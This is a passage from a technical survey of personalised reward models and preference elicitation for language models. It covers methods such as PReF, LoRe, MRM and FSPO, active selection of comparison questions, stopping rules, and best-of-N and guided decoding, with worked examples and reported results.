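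That 50 per cent reflects missing evidence, since none of the three choices set brevity against informality. One well-chosen comparison could settle which the user values more, which is why PReF also selects the comparisons it shows. The 76 per cent depends heavily on the penalty. With β = 0.1 the weights become (1.76, −1.76) and the same prediction rises to 97 per cent. With no penalty the weights grow without limit, because all three answers are consistent. After so few answers, a developer can trust the model's ranking of responses more than its probabilities.

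### PReF with simulated and real users

In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues generated responses using system prompts that PRISM participants had written, and these responses beat unpersonalised ones in 61.9 per cent of comparisons. PReF's responses did so in 76.7 per cent after five answers and 80.2 per cent after ten. However, the judges were language models simulating the participants, and PReF had learned its base functions from the choices of similar simulated users, which may have favoured PReF.

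For a small study with real people, the researchers recruited 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT (a chart of the results shows 25). Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The system learned the person's weights from the first 15 choices. The last 15 were a test, but participants weren't told about the switch. The test compared GPT-4o's standard response with a revision of it. The system picked this revision from a pool in different styles, choosing the one that scored highest under the person's weights. Participants preferred the personalised response 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6 per cent.

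Some participants chose the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions, which came from simulated users with seven simple traits such as length and humour, did not cover what the indifferent group cared about. The study compared personalised revisions only with unrevised answers, so part of the 67 per cent may come from revisions that most people would have liked. A comparison with revisions chosen for another participant would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of general improvement.

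### Prototypes, latent vectors and starting weights

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user by an ideal point in the space of possible responses and gives a response a higher reward the closer it lies to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from all users, so the system again needs to estimate only a few weights for a new user. An ideal point can directly express a preference for medium-length answers, whereas a weighted sum needs a base function that peaks at medium length. In a second version of *PAL*, each prototype supplies a direction that depends on the prompt. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) notes that this version is a special case of the weighted sum.

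With ten answers from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6 per cent of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The task was easier than it sounds. The "preference" in this version of the data was summary length, with a majority who always wanted longer summaries and a minority who wanted shorter ones. Ten answers only had to show which of the two groups a person belonged to. On simulated users with more varied tastes, Shenfeld and colleagues measured PAL at 56, 59 and 61 per cent after 5, 10 and 20 answers, compared with 77, 83 and 85 per cent for PReF. (Their table describes these figures as win rates, while the text describes them as accuracy in ranking unseen responses.)

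Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an encoder network to turn a user's comparisons into a latent vector, a list of numbers with no set meaning. The reward network takes this vector as an extra input, so nothing has to be fitted for a new user. Adding noise to the vector during training helps the reward network give sensible scores for vectors it has not seen. In the same test, VPL scored 78 per cent after five answers, slightly more than PReF, but it scored 80 per cent after 10 answers and no higher after 20. The encoder has to extract all its information from the answers in one pass, and it apparently made little use of the later ones.

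LoRe uses the same weighted sum as PReF but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. This rules out the example's weights (0.59, −0.59), so LoRe would need separate functions for brevity, length, formality and informality. It learns the functions by adding one linear layer to an existing reward model, and users do not need to judge the same comparisons. With nine answers from each of 1,000 new simulated users, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of choices, compared with 86.4 per cent for one reward model trained on everyone's pooled data. Bose and colleagues had built those users' preferences as weighted sums of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. For 20 real annotators of Reddit summaries with 50 answers each, LoRe predicted 66.7 per cent of choices and the pooled model 64.3 per cent.

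Both PReF and LoRe learn their functions from data on existing users and only afterwards fit weights for a new one. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train for that second step directly. Their method, meta reward modeling (MRM), splits each training user's answers into a small set for adapting the weights and a larger set for testing them. It starts every user from the same weights w₀, takes one gradient step on the small set,

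w_i = w₀ − α × (gradient of user i's loss at w₀),

and measures the loss on the larger set. Training then changes w₀ and the base functions to reduce that final loss. If most people like brief answers, for example, w₀ might become (0.8, 0), and the model would give a brief answer a 69 per cent chance against a long one before a new user had answered anything. The penalty in PReF instead pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which means no preference.

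MRM also gives more weight in training to users whose answers it predicts badly. For new PRISM users it reached 64.9 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent without the learned starting weights, and to 64.5 per cent without the extra emphasis on hard-to-predict users. Among the tenth of new users with the least accurate predictions, accuracy was 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of that shortfall is a selection effect, because each person had only a few test conversations and some fell into the bottom tenth by chance.

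### Criteria in words

A language model can also supply the base functions, without data from other users. In Thonet and colleagues' method, FaST, GPT-4o receives a questionnaire of fewer than 100 prompts with several responses each and lists 20 features on which the responses differ, such as playfulness. A small language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature, averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. The user picks a favourite response to each prompt, and the system fits one weight per feature to these choices.

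FaST was trained on the same 64 or 50 choices as the full reward models. It predicted 69.4 per cent of the fantasy characters' new choices and 75.3 per cent of the assistant users', compared with 63.9 and 72.0 per cent for full models built on the same small language model. It was just as accurate on the assistant users with only 16 answers. Fitting the weights for all eight assistant users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while training their full reward models took 50 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. The user can also read the features and ask the system to ignore one. However, GPT-4o wrote the responses, named the features and made the users' choices, so features that it can name may fit real people less well.

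*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the criteria change from one request to the next. Its reward model reads a few of the user's past choices, writes a description of the person and a list of weighted criteria for the current request, and then scores the responses against the list. For one PRISM participant, it gave helpfulness the largest weight when the user asked for music, and added a criterion for openness to several viewpoints when the question was about moral responsibility. Fixed weights allow such a change only if the base functions depend on the topic.

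The model first learned from examples written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for ranking the user's preferred response higher and for writing criteria that matched preferences the user had stated. A last stage used harder cases. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, accuracy depended strongly on the number of past choices in the prompt:

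| Past choices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |

A pooled reward model with no information about the user scored 67.2 per cent, so personalisation reduced accuracy until the third choice. Averaging 16 separate scorings for the user and 8 based on similar users raised accuracy to 75.9 per cent. Scorings based only on similar users reached 66.9 per cent, so they could supplement the user's own choices but not replace them. However, the system has to generate about a page of text to score a response, whereas PReF needs one pass through a small network.

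### How much personalisation adds on real choices

Three of the papers tested several methods on PRISM, where the choices come from real people. The first two columns show figures for new users with about four answers each. Zhang and colleagues used a subset chosen to contain more personal preferences, so their column is not directly comparable.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
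|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.0% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% | not tested |
| MRM | not tested | 64.9% | not tested |
| P-GenRM | not tested | not tested | 65.3% |

The two results for LoRe conflict. Bose and colleagues found that it scored ten points above the pooled model, while Cai and colleagues found that it scored one point below, although both groups dropped the same kinds of users and built on the same existing reward model. Until someone explains the difference, the rerun by Cai and colleagues is the safer guide, because they had no stake in LoRe doing well. Their other results also agree with the third column in one important respect, since neither VPL nor PAL beats the pooled model in any of the three columns.

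The methods that beat the pooled reward model in the two later papers gained only one or two points. MRM reached 65.2 per cent, but it used a newer underlying reward model that most of the methods it was compared with lacked. Four answers may be too few, and people agree about much of what makes a response good, which leaves little for personal weights to explain. A developer should therefore always include a pooled reward model as a baseline. Even a real gain in predicting choices may not lead to better responses, since the two are only weakly linked.

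### When the training users lack a taste

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites such conflicting results as a reason to work out when personalised learning can succeed. In each round of Kang's setup, a random user sends a random prompt. The system samples responses from its current model, the user picks one, and the system refits both the shared base functions and every user's weights. The regret of a round is the difference in reward between the response the user would like most and the one the system ranks first. Learning counts as fast if total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs.

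The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many users, each with a reward that is exactly a weighted sum of J shared functions, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two options.
- Users and prompts come from fixed distributions, so tastes do not change.
- The system searches a closed and bounded set of models that contains the true one, and rewards vary continuously across it.
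- Each user has a single best response to each prompt, and it beats every other response by at least a fixed margin.

Suppose the system's base functions are wrong by g(x, y). User i's choices can reveal this error only through λ_i · g, the sum of its components weighted by that user's weights. Kang's diversity condition requires the average of (λ_i · g)² over users and responses to stay above some positive level for every error that would change someone's best response. A simpler sufficient condition is that the matrix G, the average of λ_iλ_iᵀ over users, has full rank, which means that the users' weights together span all J directions. If the diversity condition holds, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded total regret. If the diversity condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for any learner whose responses stay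 reasonably close to the original model's.

The second half of the theorem covers the case where the diversity condition fails, but the theorem's assumptions together seem to rule that case out. Because of the fixed margin, two models that assign nearly identical rewards must agree on every best response. The third assumption excludes any sequence of models that become indistinguishable from the truth while still recommending something different. Kang's companion result for a fixed dataset does give fast learning without a diversity condition. The theorem is more useful as a description of which errors the training users can expose than as a test that a real system might fail.

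Its guarantee also covers only the users in the training population. Suppose everyone in that population who likes brief answers also likes informal ones, and everyone who likes long answers likes formal ones. All their weights then have the form (a, −a), and G has rank one. The model learns a single function from their choices, brevity minus formality, which is enough to find each user's best response. Now suppose a new user wants answers that are brief and formal. A brief, formal response and a long, informal one both score zero under the learned function, so the model predicts 50 per cent for the choice this user feels most strongly about. Asking more questions can't resolve this prediction, as it could in the earlier example, because no weight on the learned function expresses the user's taste.

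Adding a few such people to the training data restores full rank but may not help much in practice. If 99 per cent of users have weights (1, −1) or the reverse and 1 per cent have weights (1, 1), the eigenvalues of G, which measure how strongly users' choices respond to each direction, are 1.98 and 0.02, so evidence about the rare combination is 99 times weaker. A developer can check for this by recruiting users with unusual tastes and measuring accuracy for them separately, since an average over all users would hide the problem.

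Bounded regret can also take many comparisons to level off. In Kang's simulation of ten users and ten base functions, total regret levelled off in all three runs, but the last mistake came after about 103,000 comparisons in one run and more than 225,000 in the others. That is over 10,000 answers per user, whereas a new user might give only ten once the base functions are in place.

Features named by a language model do not depend on who was in the training population, which gives FaST an advantage with rare tastes. Thonet and colleagues tested it on fantasy characters, including a barbarian called Grog, who favoured blunt and aggressive actions that GPT-4o seldom wrote. Even the actions chosen for Grog scored only 2.87 out of 5 for fit, compared with an average of 3.46 across the characters. The fitted weights still captured the direction of his taste from these poor options. A model trained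 on them wrote new actions that scored 3.30, and a language model judge preferred these to the chosen ones in 71 per cent of comparisons. This works only if one of the 20 features comes close to the user's taste, so FaST misses a preference that GPT-4o does not name, just as the brief, formal style was missed in the example.

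## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Choosing comparisons at random wastes many of a user's answers. The earlier example left open whether the user values brevity or informality more, and only a choice between a brief, formal response and a long, informal one would settle it. If the four combinations of length and formality are equally common, only one random pair in eight offers this choice. One pair in four contains two responses of the same length and formality, so the user's answer reveals nothing about either preference.

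### The uncertainty rule

PReF asks about the pair for which its current prediction could be most wrong. To find that pair, it computes how sharply its loss (the negative regularised log-likelihood) curves around the current estimate λ̂. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ, where p = σ(λ̂ · Δ).

The sum runs over the answers so far, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty. Moving the weights from λ̂ to λ raises the loss by about ½(λ − λ̂)ᵀH(λ − λ̂). The weights that remain plausible therefore lie in an ellipse around λ̂, where (λ − λ̂)ᵀH(λ − λ̂) is at most some constant c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted reward gap for a new pair with difference Δ can change within that ellipse by at most

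c × √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ).

The square root is the length of Δ in the inverse-Hessian norm. Since c is the same for every pair, the system asks about the pair whose Δ has the largest norm.

In the example, the estimate was (0.59, −0.59) with β = 1. The first two answers each have p(1 − p) = 0.23 and the third has 0.18, which gives

H ≈ [[1.41, −0.18], [−0.18, 1.41]].

| Possible next question | Difference Δ | Norm |
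|---|---|---|
| Brief and formal, or long and informal | (1, 1) | 1.28 |
| Brief and informal, or long and formal | (1, −1) | 1.12 |
| Brief or long, equally formal | (1, 0) | 0.85 |
| Formal or informal, equally long | (0, 1) | 0.85 |

The rule picks the question that makes the user choose between brevity and informality. If the user chooses the brief, formal response, the weights become about (0.88, −0.30), and the chance the model gives that response rises from 50 to 64 per cent. The opposite choice gives weights of about (0.30, −0.88).

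Doubling a difference doubles its norm, so PReF fixes the length of Δ and looks for the best direction. The best direction is the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue. Here that is (1, 1), whose eigenvalue is 1.23, compared with 1.59 for (1, −1). PReF then generates two responses whose base scores lie half a step either way along that direction. In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

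### Three alternatives

UserAlign (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*) searches a fixed pool of responses for the best one. ED-PBRL (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*) chooses all its questions in advance. MPG-DPO (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*) skips comparisons whose outcome is implied by the user's earlier choices.

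| Method | Main assumption | Test | Questions | Chosen pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | Answers contain no errors | Food suggestions, real users | 10 | 85.8% win rate | 76.7% |
| UserAlign | Answers contain no errors | Images, real users | 20 | 82.4% win rate | 79.2% |
| ED-PBRL | Before any answers, every option is equally likely to be chosen | Ten image styles, simulated users | 300 | 60.4% accuracy | 51.1% |
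| MPG-DPO | Five automatic scores capture what the user cares about | General requests, a language model as user | Three passes through a prompt collection | 60.7% win rate | 59.0% |

The rows use different measures, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared. Each ED-PBRL question also has four images instead of two.

### Finding the best response in a pool

UserAlign handles one request at a time. The system generates 20 texts or 40 images, and a pretrained encoder turns each into a vector of 64 or 512 numbers. The user's reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of these numbers, so the method needs no data from other users. Statisticians call the task best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Each round has three steps:

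1. The system fits weights to the answers so far and takes the response with the highest reward as its current best.
2. Among all weights still compatible with the answers, it looks for the rival that could beat the current best by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a threshold ε, it stops and returns the current best. Otherwise it asks the user to compare the two.

The method is fast because each answer rules out all weights that would have predicted the opposite choice. A version that allowed for noise always reached the limit of 199 questions when ε was 0.5 or less.

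In tests with simulated users and ε set to 0.5, UserAlign asked an average of 11.4 questions about food, and its final choice beat the unpersonalised response every time. Asking about 10 random pairs gave a win rate of 88.7 per cent, and asking about 199 gave 93.3 per cent. Setting ε to zero raised UserAlign's average to 19.1 questions. A consistent user could find the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons without a model, by keeping the winner each time, so there is little point in asking until the system is certain. UserAlign is more useful when it stops early or the pool is large. With a pool of 1,000 responses, 20 questions gave a win rate of 96.7 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for random pairs.

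Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half played a persona, and for them UserAlign's advantage was 11 points on food and 8.5 on images. The other half followed their own tastes, and the table shows their results. With 120 people per method, the nine-point gain on food is about 1.8 standard errors, and the three-point gain on images could easily be chance.

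UserAlign also forgets everything between requests. Ten comparisons are too many for one dinner suggestion, though they may be worthwhile for a logo.

### Planning the questions in advance

ED-PBRL uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that plans measurements to make the later estimate as precise as possible. It measures precision by the Fisher information, which is the expected value of the sum in H. For a choice among K images, this is the covariance of their feature vectors, weighted by the probability that the user picks each one. Those probabilities depend on the user's taste, which is unknown, so the method sets them all to 1/K. With two options this gives ¼ΔΔᵀ, the same amount that a question adds to H when the model gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent.

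The system builds image prompts in six steps, adding phrases for features such as style and lighting to a subject. Four policies choose the phrases at random, and the optimisation sets the probability of each phrase. The problem is concave, so any locally best plan is also the best overall. Solving it for about 5,000 phrases took ten minutes on one A100. In the example with brevity and formality, the best plan would split the questions equally between the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1).

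The plan does not depend on anyone's answers, so it can serve every user but cannot adapt to a surprising answer. Schacht and colleagues also describe a variant that plans again after each batch.

In the test, GPT-4.1-mini simulated users who each wanted one style and chose among four images at every step. The table gives an average, but results varied widely between styles. Planned questions beat random ones by 28 points on the cyberpunk style but did worse by 23 points on forest scenes, and random questions did better on three of the ten styles overall. Accuracy reached about 60 per cent after 60 choices, and the remaining 240 added little.

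### Skipping comparisons the user has already settled

MPG-DPO chooses pairs for online DPO, which repeatedly trains a model on comparisons between its own latest responses. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. A separate model scores the responses shown to the user for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality, and a regression predicts these scores for new responses. The system discards a response if every weighting of these five scores that fits the user's past choices ranks some other response above it, allowing for error in the predicted scores. From the rest, it picks the pair on which these weightings conflict most strongly.

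The three answers in the example fit any weights that don't penalise brevity or reward formality. A long, formal response is therefore ruled out whenever the pool contains a brief, informal one. The answers don't settle whether the user prefers a brief, formal response or a long, informal one, so if the pool held only those two and a long, formal response, MPG-DPO would select the same comparison as PReF.

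When Zhang and colleagues filtered responses and then paired the remaining ones at random, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 59.0 per cent, the same as for plain online DPO. They also proved that the share of questions that include dominated responses tends to zero, but the system decides which responses are dominated using the preferences it has inferred, which may be wrong. The evidence for personalisation is also weak, because the "users" were general-purpose language models judging quality, and the gain over random pairs was 0.6 to 1.6 points across three judges.

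Other work on online DPO found even less benefit from choosing pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested a method that selects prompts on which the model is uncertain, then response pairs with a large gap in implied reward. The method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each update took about 20 times as long. The clearest benefit of selection was stability. With Gemma-2B, random pairs sometimes caused training to collapse, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, but with selected pairs it stayed almost unchanged. The study covered one selection method and models of up to 7 billion weights.

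These results are compatible with the gain Shenfeld and colleagues reported. Online DPO adjusts millions of weights using many comparisons, and random pairs provide enough variety. PReF estimates a handful of weights from only ten or twenty answers, so an uninformative question harms its estimate much more.

### When to stop

A fixed number of questions is too many for some users and too few for others. *VISTA* (2026), by Xu, Adams and colleagues, stops asking questions when the expected information from the best remaining one falls below a set fraction of its initial value. On the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics and other social questions, it stopped after 6 per cent of the questionnaire. The answers it had collected improved predictions of a person's other answers by 94 per cent as much as the full history did.

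The same rule works with the inverse-Hessian norm. In the example, the largest norm is 1.41 before the user answers any questions. Halving the norm in every direction requires the sum of H's eigenvalues to rise by 6, and each question can add at most 0.5, so it takes at least 12 questions. A developer who wants to ask fewer must accept more uncertainty or start from better weights.

Some users never reach the threshold, because their answers are noisy or they are nearly indifferent. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) therefore caps the number of comparisons. Its procedure stops when the estimated risk of a loss above 5 per cent is at most 10 per cent, or after 2n comparisons beyond the initial n. In one setting, 32 per cent of runs ended at the cap. For preference weights, a sensible rule is to stop when the largest norm among realistic pairs falls below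 the chosen fraction, or after about 15 questions.

### What can go wrong

The least certain direction may combine traits that rarely occur together. A response written to match it can be odd, and the base functions may score it inaccurately because they were not trained on anything similar. Choosing the pair with the largest norm from responses the model would generate anyway avoids this, but makes the questions slightly less informative.

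Even when a question is realistic, the user may see two poor answers. Puech (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, measures this by adding up how far each displayed response falls short of the user's best option. In the example, the most informative question leaves out the brief, informal response that the user probably wants, and each displayed response falls short by 0.59 under the current weights. Such shortfalls matter more when the comparison replaces a normal answer than when it takes place in a separate setup session.

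**Inconsistent answers.** UserAlign can rule out the user's true weights after one mistaken answer, although it still beat random pairs in a small test with noisy simulated users. AMPLe, the method in Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, never rules out any weights. It assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and chooses questions that split the probability in half. After each answer, it multiplies each set's probability by 1 − γ if the weights agree with the answer and by γ if they don't, then rescales. With γ at 0.1, a mistaken answer makes the true weights nine times less likely relative to another set that agrees with it. One later correct answer that agrees with the true weights but not the other set restores the original ratio. MPG-DPO instead discards answers that strongly contradict everything it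 has inferred, which removes some errors but could also hide a real change of taste.

A question about religion or politics can be highly informative because a user's answer predicts many of their other answers, but it also reveals private traits. The uncertainty rule doesn't account for this disclosure, so the developer has to exclude sensitive topics or penalize them. The same applies to comparisons, since a choice between two essays on abortion can reveal as much as a direct question.

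Xu and colleagues cite survey research showing that people answer with less care as a questionnaire goes on. Adaptive selection can make this worse by removing the easy choices. The Mechanical Turk sessions, with 10 or 20 comparisons and a short final evaluation, averaged 7.5 minutes, which is a long time to spend before getting any benefit.

### When to ask nothing

A question is worth asking if the answer will improve later tasks enough to outweigh the user's effort and loss of privacy. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, describe a travel-booking agent that doesn't know which seat the user prefers. If asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05, asking is worthwhile only if the user will make more than three bookings. An agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask, because the penalty is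 larger than the improvement to any single booking.

In simulated tests over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth asking about justified a question only because they would be used repeatedly. A method that judged each task separately found 5 per cent of these preferences, while one that estimated future use found 80 per cent. Asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing, as did letting a language model pick the preferences that seemed most worth knowing.

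If a preference will rarely matter, or edits and follow-up messages will soon reveal it, the system should answer the request and learn from what the user does next. Questions are most useful for lasting preferences that ordinary use would not reveal.

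## Steering a shared model without changing its weights for each user

A system can use an estimate of a user's taste to change what the model writes while all users share one set of weights. It can describe the user in the prompt, or use a reward function estimated for that user to choose among candidate responses or tokens. A developer can also train the shared model on many users' data in advance so that it adapts better to a new user's examples.

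### Putting the user in the prompt

A prompt can hold a written profile, examples of the user's past writing or comparisons marked with the user's choices. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o each PRISM participant's demographics, stated preferences, conversations and choices, and asked it to write a short profile of that person. LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing, instead uses keyword search to retrieve three of the user's earlier texts for each request, such as headlines a journalist wrote for similar articles.

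Comparisons work in the same way, with each prompt followed by the response the user chose and the one the user rejected. This requires no fitting, so a new comparison takes effect at the next request, but it makes the prompt longer. Eight comparisons with 30-token prompts and 150-token responses add about 2,600 tokens to every request, while a 200-word profile adds about 270. The model processes prompt tokens in parallel, so they cause less delay than the same number of generated tokens, but they still cost money. The prompted models in *PRISM-X* used 38 times as many tokens as the fine-tuned ones.

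### Sampling several responses and keeping the best

A reward for one user, such as the weighted sum that Shenfeld and colleagues fit from ten answers, also defines how the model should ideally respond. The formula is the exact solution from the derivation of DPO, with user u's reward in place of the shared one:

π_u(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r_u(x, y)/β) / Z_u(x).

This is reward-tilted sampling. The earlier user has weights of 0.59 for brevity and −0.59 for formality. If the base model writes the four combinations of length and formality equally often, setting β to 0.2 raises the chance of a brief, informal response from 25 to 90 per cent.

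A system cannot sample from this formula directly, because Z_u(x) is a sum over every possible response. The usual approximation is best-of-N sampling, in which the base model generates N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In the example, at least one of eight responses is brief and informal 90 per cent of the time.

Each extra candidate helps less than the one before (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). Going from 8 to 16 candidates raises the figure in the example only from 90 to 99 per cent. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger pool can also do harm, since a response that scores well only because the reward is wrong becomes easier to find. The KL divergence of best-of-N's output from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for 8 candidates and 3.2 for 64. The scaling law of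 Aouad and colleagues implies that a reward learned from 20 comparisons alone supports a divergence of about 3, so pools much larger than 64 are unlikely to help.

The score can also come from a written preference. *REAR* (2026) treats a model with the preference in its prompt as maximising two rewards, one for answering the question and one for satisfying the preference. It uses this split to score candidates.

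Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much choosing among several outputs could improve personalization. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 64 candidates for each request, with the user's profile or past texts in the prompt. The nine datasets included headlines, tweets and long answers. An oracle picked the candidate closest to the user's reference text by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The oracle's score was still rising at 64 candidates. The best of four general reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, achieved at most 23 per cent of the oracle's gain, and on long answers its choice was no better than a single sample.

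The oracle overstates what a real selector could achieve, because some of the 64 candidates match the reference by luck. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score also had the highest score on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, in only 12 to 37 per cent of pools.

Ma and colleagues also trained a selector with 2.8 million weights, which predicts a candidate's relative ROUGE-L score from the language model's vectors for the request, the profile and the candidate. It beat the general reward models on all nine datasets, on both ROUGE-L and BLEU. However, giving each user another user's data changed the ROUGE-L scores of this selector, PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe by at most 0.0008 on the three recommendation datasets. The selectors had apparently learned which candidates resemble human writing in general, while the personalisation came from the profile in the prompt.

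On one workstation graphics card, generating 64 short texts took 0.65 seconds and 64 long answers took about 11 seconds. Scoring 64 candidates with an 8-billion-weight reward model took another 2.4 seconds on average. The small selector took 0.13 seconds, almost all of it spent recomputing vectors that the software could have saved during generation. Because the user sees nothing until the whole pool is ready, best-of-N suits headlines and subject lines better than long chat answers.

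### Steering each token

Reward-guided decoding writes only one response. At each step it takes the k most probable next tokens, scores each token v by

log π₀(v | x, earlier tokens) + λ × r_u(v | x, earlier tokens),

and keeps the highest-scoring one. The number λ sets how strongly the reward counts against the model's own probabilities. The user can read the response as it appears, but the reward model has to score k possible continuations at every step, unless its design lets it score all tokens in one pass.

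The table compares the costs for a 300-token response. The numbers are illustrative.

| Method | Extra input | Tokens generated | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word profile | 270 tokens | 300 | Very small |
| Eight retrieved comparisons | 2,600 tokens | 300 | A search and a longer wait for the first word |
| Soft prompt | 10 vectors | 300 | Very small |
| Best of 16 | None | 4,800 | No text until all 16 are written and scored |
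| Guided decoding, k = 10 | None | 300 | Up to 3,000 reward scores during the response |

Ma and colleagues reduced the computation needed for guidance by intervening only when the model was uncertain about the next token, which happened on 4 to 39 per cent of steps. On short texts and long answers, this worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four samples. The improvement over a random sample probably came mainly from always taking the most probable token, rather than from steering. When the researchers raised the uncertainty threshold so that the system rarely intervened, scores changed by at most about 0.005 in either direction.

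### Training a model to learn from a few comparisons

An ordinary model was not trained to infer a person's taste from eight choices. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train for exactly this in *FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimisation. It is a form of meta-learning, in which each user counts as a separate task and training improves how well the model handles a new task after a few examples. MRM, described earlier, adapts to a user by a gradient step on a few weights. In FSPO the adaptation happens in the prompt:

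1. Training picks a user and puts four or eight of that user's comparisons in the prompt x.
2. It takes another comparison by the same user, with preferred response a and rejected response b.
3. It updates the shared weights so that the model, having read the earlier choices, favours a over b.

The loss for the held-out comparison is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)).

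This loss, called IPO, stops rewarding a larger gap once h reaches the target 1/(2β), whereas the DPO loss always rewards a larger gap. The two losses performed similarly here, with win rates of 82.6 per cent for IPO and 81.3 per cent for DPO. After training, all users share the same fixed weights, and a new user's comparisons go in the prompt.

A second version first writes a description of the user, then answers using both the description and the comparisons. To train the model to write these descriptions, Singh and colleagues sampled descriptions from it and treated the one closer in meaning to the true description as preferred. Users can read the description, but it can be vague or wrong. For one simulated user, a travel blogger who valued long-term financial security, the model described someone who put personal growth and human connection above material wealth, and it did not mention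 travel or blogging.

Few datasets contain enough comparisons per person for this training, so the researchers generated more than one million synthetic preferences. Their general question-answering task had 1,500 simulated users. To vary the responses, a model listed different viewpoints on each question and wrote a response from each. To keep each user's choices consistent, GPT-4o added facts to user descriptions that did not determine a choice. For example, if a description omitted diet, GPT-4o chose at random between a vegan recipe and a steakhouse, then added a matching fact to the description. This cut the entropy of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin toss.

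Across three tasks, GPT-4o, judging from the simulated user's description, preferred FSPO's responses to the original Llama 3.2 3B's 87 per cent of the time on average. On the question-answering task, the untrained model had a win rate of 63.2 per cent with comparisons in its prompt. FSPO reached 82.6 per cent, and 90.3 with the written description, close to the 90.9 of the original model with the true description in its prompt. Ordinary IPO tuning reached 72.4 per cent, so much of FSPO's advantage seems to come from general preference tuning. FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7 per cent with one comparison to 72.1 with four and 82.6 with eight.

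In a test with 50 real people and 11 questions, FSPO won 68 per cent of comparisons against the original model and 72 per cent against one fine-tuned on the synthetic responses, or about 70 per cent overall. Neither of those models was given any information about the participant, so, as in the PReF study, part of the gain may not come from personalisation. The questions covered topics such as hobbies and travel, and the researchers deliberately left out political and moral values.

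### A learned soft prompt for each user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced P-DPO, which replaces the text about the user with a learned soft prompt, usually ten vectors long. User i's soft prompt is e₀ + o_i, the sum of a shared prompt e₀ and a personal offset o_i. It can also be a weighted sum of K shared soft prompts, and in that case the system stores only K weights per user.

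Write m(e) for the DPO log-ratio gap when the model reads soft prompt e before the request:

m(e) = log(π(a | x, e)/π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x, e)/π₀(b | x)).

For each comparison by user i, training minimises

−α log σ(β m(e_i)) − (1 − α) log σ(β m(e₀)).

The first part fits the model to the comparison using the user's own soft prompt. The second fits it to the same comparison using the generic soft prompt, e₀, so that e₀ captures what users have in common and can be used for people with no data. In most of the experiments, α was 0.5. Training also changes the language model's weights, but all users share the updated weights.

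In a test with ten simulated annotators, seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. P-DPO wrote long summaries for the seven and empty responses for the other three. Li, Zhou and colleagues count this as correct, since an empty response is the shortest possible. No response in the training data was empty, so the result also shows how far a reward learned from comparisons can extrapolate.

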